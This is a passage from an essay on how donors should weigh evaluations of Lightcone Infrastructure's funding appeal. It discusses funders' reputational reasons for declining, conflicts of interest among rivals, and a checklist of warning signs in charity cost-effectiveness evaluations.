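A refusal to fund can be as hard to interpret as praise. Lightcone says the large funders it lost stopped giving for reasons other than effectiveness, and Habryka expects the EA Infrastructure Fund's new leaders not to fund Lightcone because they will be more wary of being associated with it.

Reputation can affect effectiveness, though. A funder who avoids Lightcone because the association would reduce its influence in Washington is claiming that the association does harm, and a donor should ask what evidence the funder has. A donor also shouldn't count the absence of large funders twice, once as proof that Lightcone is underrated and again as a reason why extra money would do more good.

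Rivals also have interests that may bias their opinions. A Manifund board member who commented on Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal wanted Manifund, rather than Lightcone, to build new grantmaking software, and admitted not knowing how much the board role affected that opinion.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that effective altruists' money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Lightcone doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because the movement's largest funder won't support it. But the criticism applies to infrastructure more than to most charity, since donors to a forum or venue often use it themselves. Those donors may be right about its value, but outsiders will probably want evidence that doesn't come from its users.

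### Warning signs of a poor evaluation

A donor who relies on someone else's evaluation should be suspicious if:

- it reports page views, posts or people trained, but gives no costs;
- it treats the average return on past spending as the value of the next dollar;
- it compares a venue with having no venue, when the clients could book a hotel;
- it discusses possible harm in the text but leaves it out of the arithmetic;
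- it gives two organisations full credit for the same person's career;
- it sets the best story about infrastructure against the average research grant, or the reverse;
- it gives one precise answer without saying which input would change it;
- it quotes only people who use the service, and nobody who stopped giving.

By these standards, Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal does well on openness because it reprints criticism, but its calculations mostly estimate the value of past work and leave out possible harm.
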